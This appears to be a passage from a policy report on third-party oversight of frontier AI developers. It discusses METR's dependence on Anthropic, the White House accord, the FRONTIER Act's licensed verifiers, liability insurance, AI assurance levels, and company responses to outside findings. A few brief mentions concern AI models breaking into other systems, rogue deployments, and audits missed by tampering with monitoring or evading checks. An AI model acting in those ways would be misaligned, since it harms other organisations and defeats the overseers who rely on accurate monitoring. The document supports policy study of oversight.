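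Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR and other evaluators who need a company's permission to see its systems cannot be fully independent of it operationally. METR's disclosures about the *Frontier Risk Report* show that this dependence affected its work, including by making it more lenient about some redactions.

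It is hard to tell whether this dependence has also affected METR's conclusions about risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk level in October 2025, in March and May 2026, and again in its November review of the automated R&D section. Either a low risk or METR's wish to be invited back could explain this agreement. METR's willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate makes the second explanation less likely. But objecting to an argument strains a working relationship less than rejecting its conclusion would, and METR has not yet had to reject Anthropic's conclusion in these reviews.

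Anthropic could reduce the dependence without waiting for a law. It could guarantee METR access for several years, so that nobody at the company could end the arrangement after an unfavourable report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also use its power to request reviews, and choose for itself the reviewer and which sections to review. The executives who decide on a release would then no longer choose who checks their reasons for it.

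## Laws, accords and proposals on who checks AI developers

METR could examine Anthropic's models because Anthropic gave it access. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would have an independent outsider check their safety controls. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

### The White House accord

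The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that it expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
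2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The board committee is a useful addition because an unwelcome finding would reach directors even if executives disagreed with it. But the external auditor's task is narrow, since an auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring runs as designed without asking whether it covers the right dangers or how much risk remains. Boeing's work on MCAS, in which neither Boeing nor the FAA's reviewers found a broken rule, might well have passed such an audit.

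The accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could keep the promise with either a long investigation or a quick look at a few controls by the firm that helped design them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if assessors needed accreditation. The criticism is still correct, and Schellman's competitors would have to meet the same standards.

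The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates the following January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. On that timetable, they will choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will check.

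### What the law requires in December 2026

Governments have passed several measures that mention outside checking, but few of them require it.

| Measure | Status | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but need not hire an auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |
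| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Signatories commit to outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | The government tests models before release |

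The EU's code has the most specific commitment to outside evaluation. A signatory chooses the evaluators, and may go without them if the model is about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed or if the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and as a last resort it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. None of the measures in the table makes an outsider's approval a condition of release.

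California's law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies some power to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules. Rules made too early could lock in bad policies, and waiting too long could leave the public exposed.

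The law's effect depends heavily on how California implements it. The state has to decide which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first. The Carnegie writers think California also needs a stronger supply of evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. A framework can satisfy a disclosure rule and still be too vague for anyone to check, as the low scores SaferAI gave companies' frameworks suggest.

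Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53.

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's pilot uses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify AI developers. The government decides what outcomes it wants, and the IVOs work out how to test for them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and Ball proposed a version called "private governance". The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.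 SB 813, a California bill that Fathom backed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but failed in 2026.

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It sets out two kinds of outside check and would require the largest companies to undergo both.

| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
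|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Question | Has the developer substantially followed its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Checker | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
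| Timing | Once a year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the department at the same time; the developer publishes a redacted copy |

The annual audit is the weaker check because the developer writes the framework, so a company that made vague promises could easily comply. An IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough and would also assess models that the company uses only internally.

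The bill would correct several weaknesses in METR's arrangements with developers. An IVO could demand unredacted records and interviews, and would have to disclose any important limit on its access. The developer could not withdraw after seeing the report. It could redact the public version, but officials could read the full text and review cuts they thought excessive. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days.

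An IVO would have no number to compare its risk estimate with. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year. If the IVO simply compares expected values, the model passes as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below

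$10 billion / $1 trillion = 1 in 100.

If the benefits are $100 billion, the limit rises to 1 in 10. The most valuable models could therefore carry the most risk, and a developer could pass by forecasting larger benefits without making the model safer. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour does not rise when an aircraft is more profitable.

The developer would have to describe how it plans to respond to an IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. The bill leaves rules on when a developer must make the recommended changes to later regulations.

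The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

This is a serious power, but it reverses aviation's burden of proof. The FAA must be satisfied with an aircraft before it can fly, while under the bill a model could stay on sale until the Secretary had enough evidence to stop it. The small rogue deployments METR warned about in early 2026 would probably not have qualified as an imminent catastrophe.

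*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a single national standard that avoids "a patchwork of state regulations". The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. One standard would be cheaper to follow, but if the federal check proved weak, no state could require a better one.

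An earlier discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have required an IVO for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill exempts many of these companies. Under the draft, an IVO would have lost its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, even if it had warned the developer. The July bill improves this rule by excusing an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Without that exception, IVOs would have had a reason to avoid the riskiest developers, which most need checking.

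The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the largest developers could wait until the end of June 2028 to hire an IVO, assuming the Commerce Department took its full 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO the day it finished them.

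### Whether developers should hire their own verifiers

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which would give IVOs a reason to be lenient.

Supporters answer that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers would be closer to the work, could revise their tests without waiting for a new regulation, and would have to compete with one another. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers as the gap widens between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them.

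The case for using private experts is strong, because the FAA's Boeing office had far too few engineers to check everything itself, and an AI regulator would have to recruit from companies that pay much more. But a government could use private experts without letting developers choose them. It could license several IVOs, assign one to each developer and pay them from a levy. The bill already makes large developers pay fees to fund a registration scheme, so the department would have some of the means to collect a levy.

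Competition among verifiers is a weaker argument when the developer is the customer. Verifiers would compete on quality only if developers wanted the strictest verifier or the government removed careless ones. Gujarat's pollution auditors also competed, and many passed factories that were over the limit.

The problem is made worse because only a handful of companies would need an IVO. If there were five such companies and five IVOs, each IVO would have one client on average, and would lose all its income from this work if that client left. The bill would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report where their money comes from, but it does not forbid them to depend on a single client.

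Under the bill, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This is a good safeguard if a different IVO does the work without seeing the original answers, but the bill requires neither condition. It also does not require the department to recheck a regular sample.

A lenient IVO would also face little legal risk. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Few would take the work without this protection, since one successful lawsuit could bankrupt any small assessor. But the protection means the main penalty for carelessness is the loss of a licence, perhaps years later.

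Germer (2026) makes a related complaint in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article in a trade publication for accountants. Germer calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill does require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. That would not help if the developer never recorded its reasoning, or if its staff put that reasoning in an email that no reviewer saw, as Boeing's experts on MCAS did.

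### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes that governments require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have to pay claims on risks they underestimated. An IVO that makes the same mistake does not have to pay.

A developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium. But the insurer would decide what information it needed before quoting a price, and could charge more or refuse cover if the developer withheld any. The insurer's risk estimate would normally stay private. The insurer could stop a release only if the law required developers to have cover before releasing a model.

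The incentive is weaker than it sounds for rare disasters. An insurer's expected cost is

yearly chance of a claim × amount it must pay.

Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover and the insurer puts the chance of a claim that large at 1 in 1,000 a year. The insurer's expected cost is then $1 million a year. If the developer halves the risk, its premium might fall by about $500,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act's largest category covers companies that spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so this saving would hardly affect their decisions.

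The limit on cover also means that the insurer would pay only $1 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe, so the premium would reflect 1 per cent of the harm. Raising the requirement to $100 billion would increase the expected cost to $100 million a year, which even a large developer would notice, but few insurers could pay a claim that large. An insurer that would go bankrupt at $10 billion has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion.

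Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has combined private insurance for US nuclear reactors with a legal limit on total liability. It now also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. AI developers could form a similar pool. This would give them a financial reason to care about one another's safety, and they understand one another's technology better than any insurer does.

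Insurers would also lack data. An insurer that badly underestimated the chance of a catastrophe would probably go many years without a claim, while undercutting more careful competitors. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the business. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about exclusions for AI risks.

Insurance is better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as models breaking into other companies' systems. Insurers could learn from those claims within a few years, and developers with worse records would pay more. The claims and premiums would give useful evidence about how well a company controls its models, though they would not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

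### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. Each level describes how much confidence to place in an audit, not how safe the company is, so a very thorough audit could show with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through a remote connection, some private information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
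| 2, moderate | Several months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, any system or decision, relevant messages | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

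They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to level 2 in length and access but covered only one question.

The levels would make it harder for a company to present a short test as a full audit. A report at level 1 might state that auditors found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. Readers would know from the level that the auditors had largely relied on the company's own statements for everything else.

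Even a level 3 audit would be cheap for the largest developers. At an assumed $5 million a year, it would cost about 0.15 per cent of a $3.3 billion AI budget. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle, and Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

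The scheme lets developers pay their own auditors until level 3, when the money must come from someone else. At level 2, auditors must disclose their terms, have several sources of income and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The highest levels need technical tools that do not exist yet, but a common fund to pay auditors needs none of them, so there is no technical reason to wait for level 3 to create one.

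Publication could also make companies look better than they were. The proposal lets a developer correct problems before the results come out, which is good for safety. But if the report describes only the corrected version, readers will not learn how many mistakes the company's own assessment missed. METR avoided this in May 2026 by publishing reviews of both versions of Anthropic's argument.

Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could gain from more auditing. These include the model evaluators Apollo Research and METR (which does not charge for assessments), the certification company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. The AI Underwriting Company has a certificate for AI agents, which it offers with the professional body for American accountants alongside a standard security audit, according to Desai. Another contributor came from Fathom, the group promoting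 IVOs. The contributors took part as individuals, and not all of them endorsed every claim. Their experience helps explain the proposal's detailed description of audits, but their employers' interests are a reason for more caution about its conclusion that the world needs many more auditors.

### A government assessor

A government could do the assessments itself. It would choose its own staff and pay them from taxes or from fees on developers, so no company could hire a more lenient assessor. The law could give these assessors access to models and records, require them to publish their findings and forbid a release without their approval. The FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already have similar powers over aircraft designs and reactors.

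The June discussion draft would have given a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and made evaluating AI systems one of its duties. To help with recruitment, it would have let the department pay scientific and engineering staff up to the vice-president's salary, which is generous for the civil service but well below what leading AI companies can offer. The July bill instead requires the department to license IVOs and read their reports.

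A government may also have its own reasons to be lenient. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act will help keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and an official with that aim may hesitate to delay a leading American model. German supervisors were more lenient with their country's largest banks than the European Central Bank was. A government's own risk estimate can also be wrong. The FAA made its own calculation after the first MAX crash and was too optimistic about pilots.

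An approval requirement would also make every delay expensive. If a developer would replace a model after six months, a three-month assessment would take up half the model's commercial life. To avoid this, assessors would have to be embedded in the company during development, or the requirement would have to apply only to models that meet a simple threshold, such as a large increase in computing power.

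The next table compares the proposals. Its entries for insurance and a government assessor describe a typical design for each, since the details would depend on the law.

| Proposal | Who selects the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | What the public sees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Undefined | Undefined | Developer |
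| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Redacted report | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer chooses the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer requires for cover | Probably little | Insurer, if cover is compulsory |
| Assurance levels 1 and 2 | Developer, on standard terms | Usually the developer | Limited at level 1, extensive at level 2 | Summary or redacted report | Developer |
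| Assurance levels 3 and 4 | Several accredited auditors; independent selection at level 4 | Someone other than the developer | Nearly everything | Summary or redacted report | Developer, unless a law adds a regulator |
| Government assessor | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law requires | Government, if approval is compulsory |

These arrangements can be combined. A government could assign private auditors who work at level 2, require developers to buy insurance for ordinary harms, and keep the power to stop a release. This would use private expertise without giving developers control over who checks them.

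### What companies do with outside findings

An accurate assessment can still have no effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. It classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met the paper's criteria for significant risk.

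For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent, the study found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. A response counted if the company described a particular change, such as a new safeguard or an access limit, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the warnings behind the 86 per cent figure. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid helping attackers, or credit the fix to its own staff. If companies had silently dealt with half of these 154 warnings, the share with a real response would rise from 14 to 57 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, because developers have no general duty to answer.

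A legal duty to commission audits may not be enough either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. The group warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of harm or protect AI companies more than the public.

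Even well-meaning assessors can measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It is also hard to foresee how people will use a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. If a law fixed one set of tests today, auditors could end up repeating them after they stopped being informative. The FRONTIER Act accounts for this risk by making obsolete methods a ground for revoking an IVO's licence.

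The bill would also create some of the records that the Belfer Center could not find. A developer would have 14 days to respond to an IVO's report, and the IVO would then judge the response. But the bill requires the developer to publish only the IVO's report and a summary of its findings. After a regular assessment, the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Commerce Department, but it has to give its own response only to the IVO. The public could read the recommendations and still not know whether the developer had followed them. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to publish their responses too, with the same limits on redaction.
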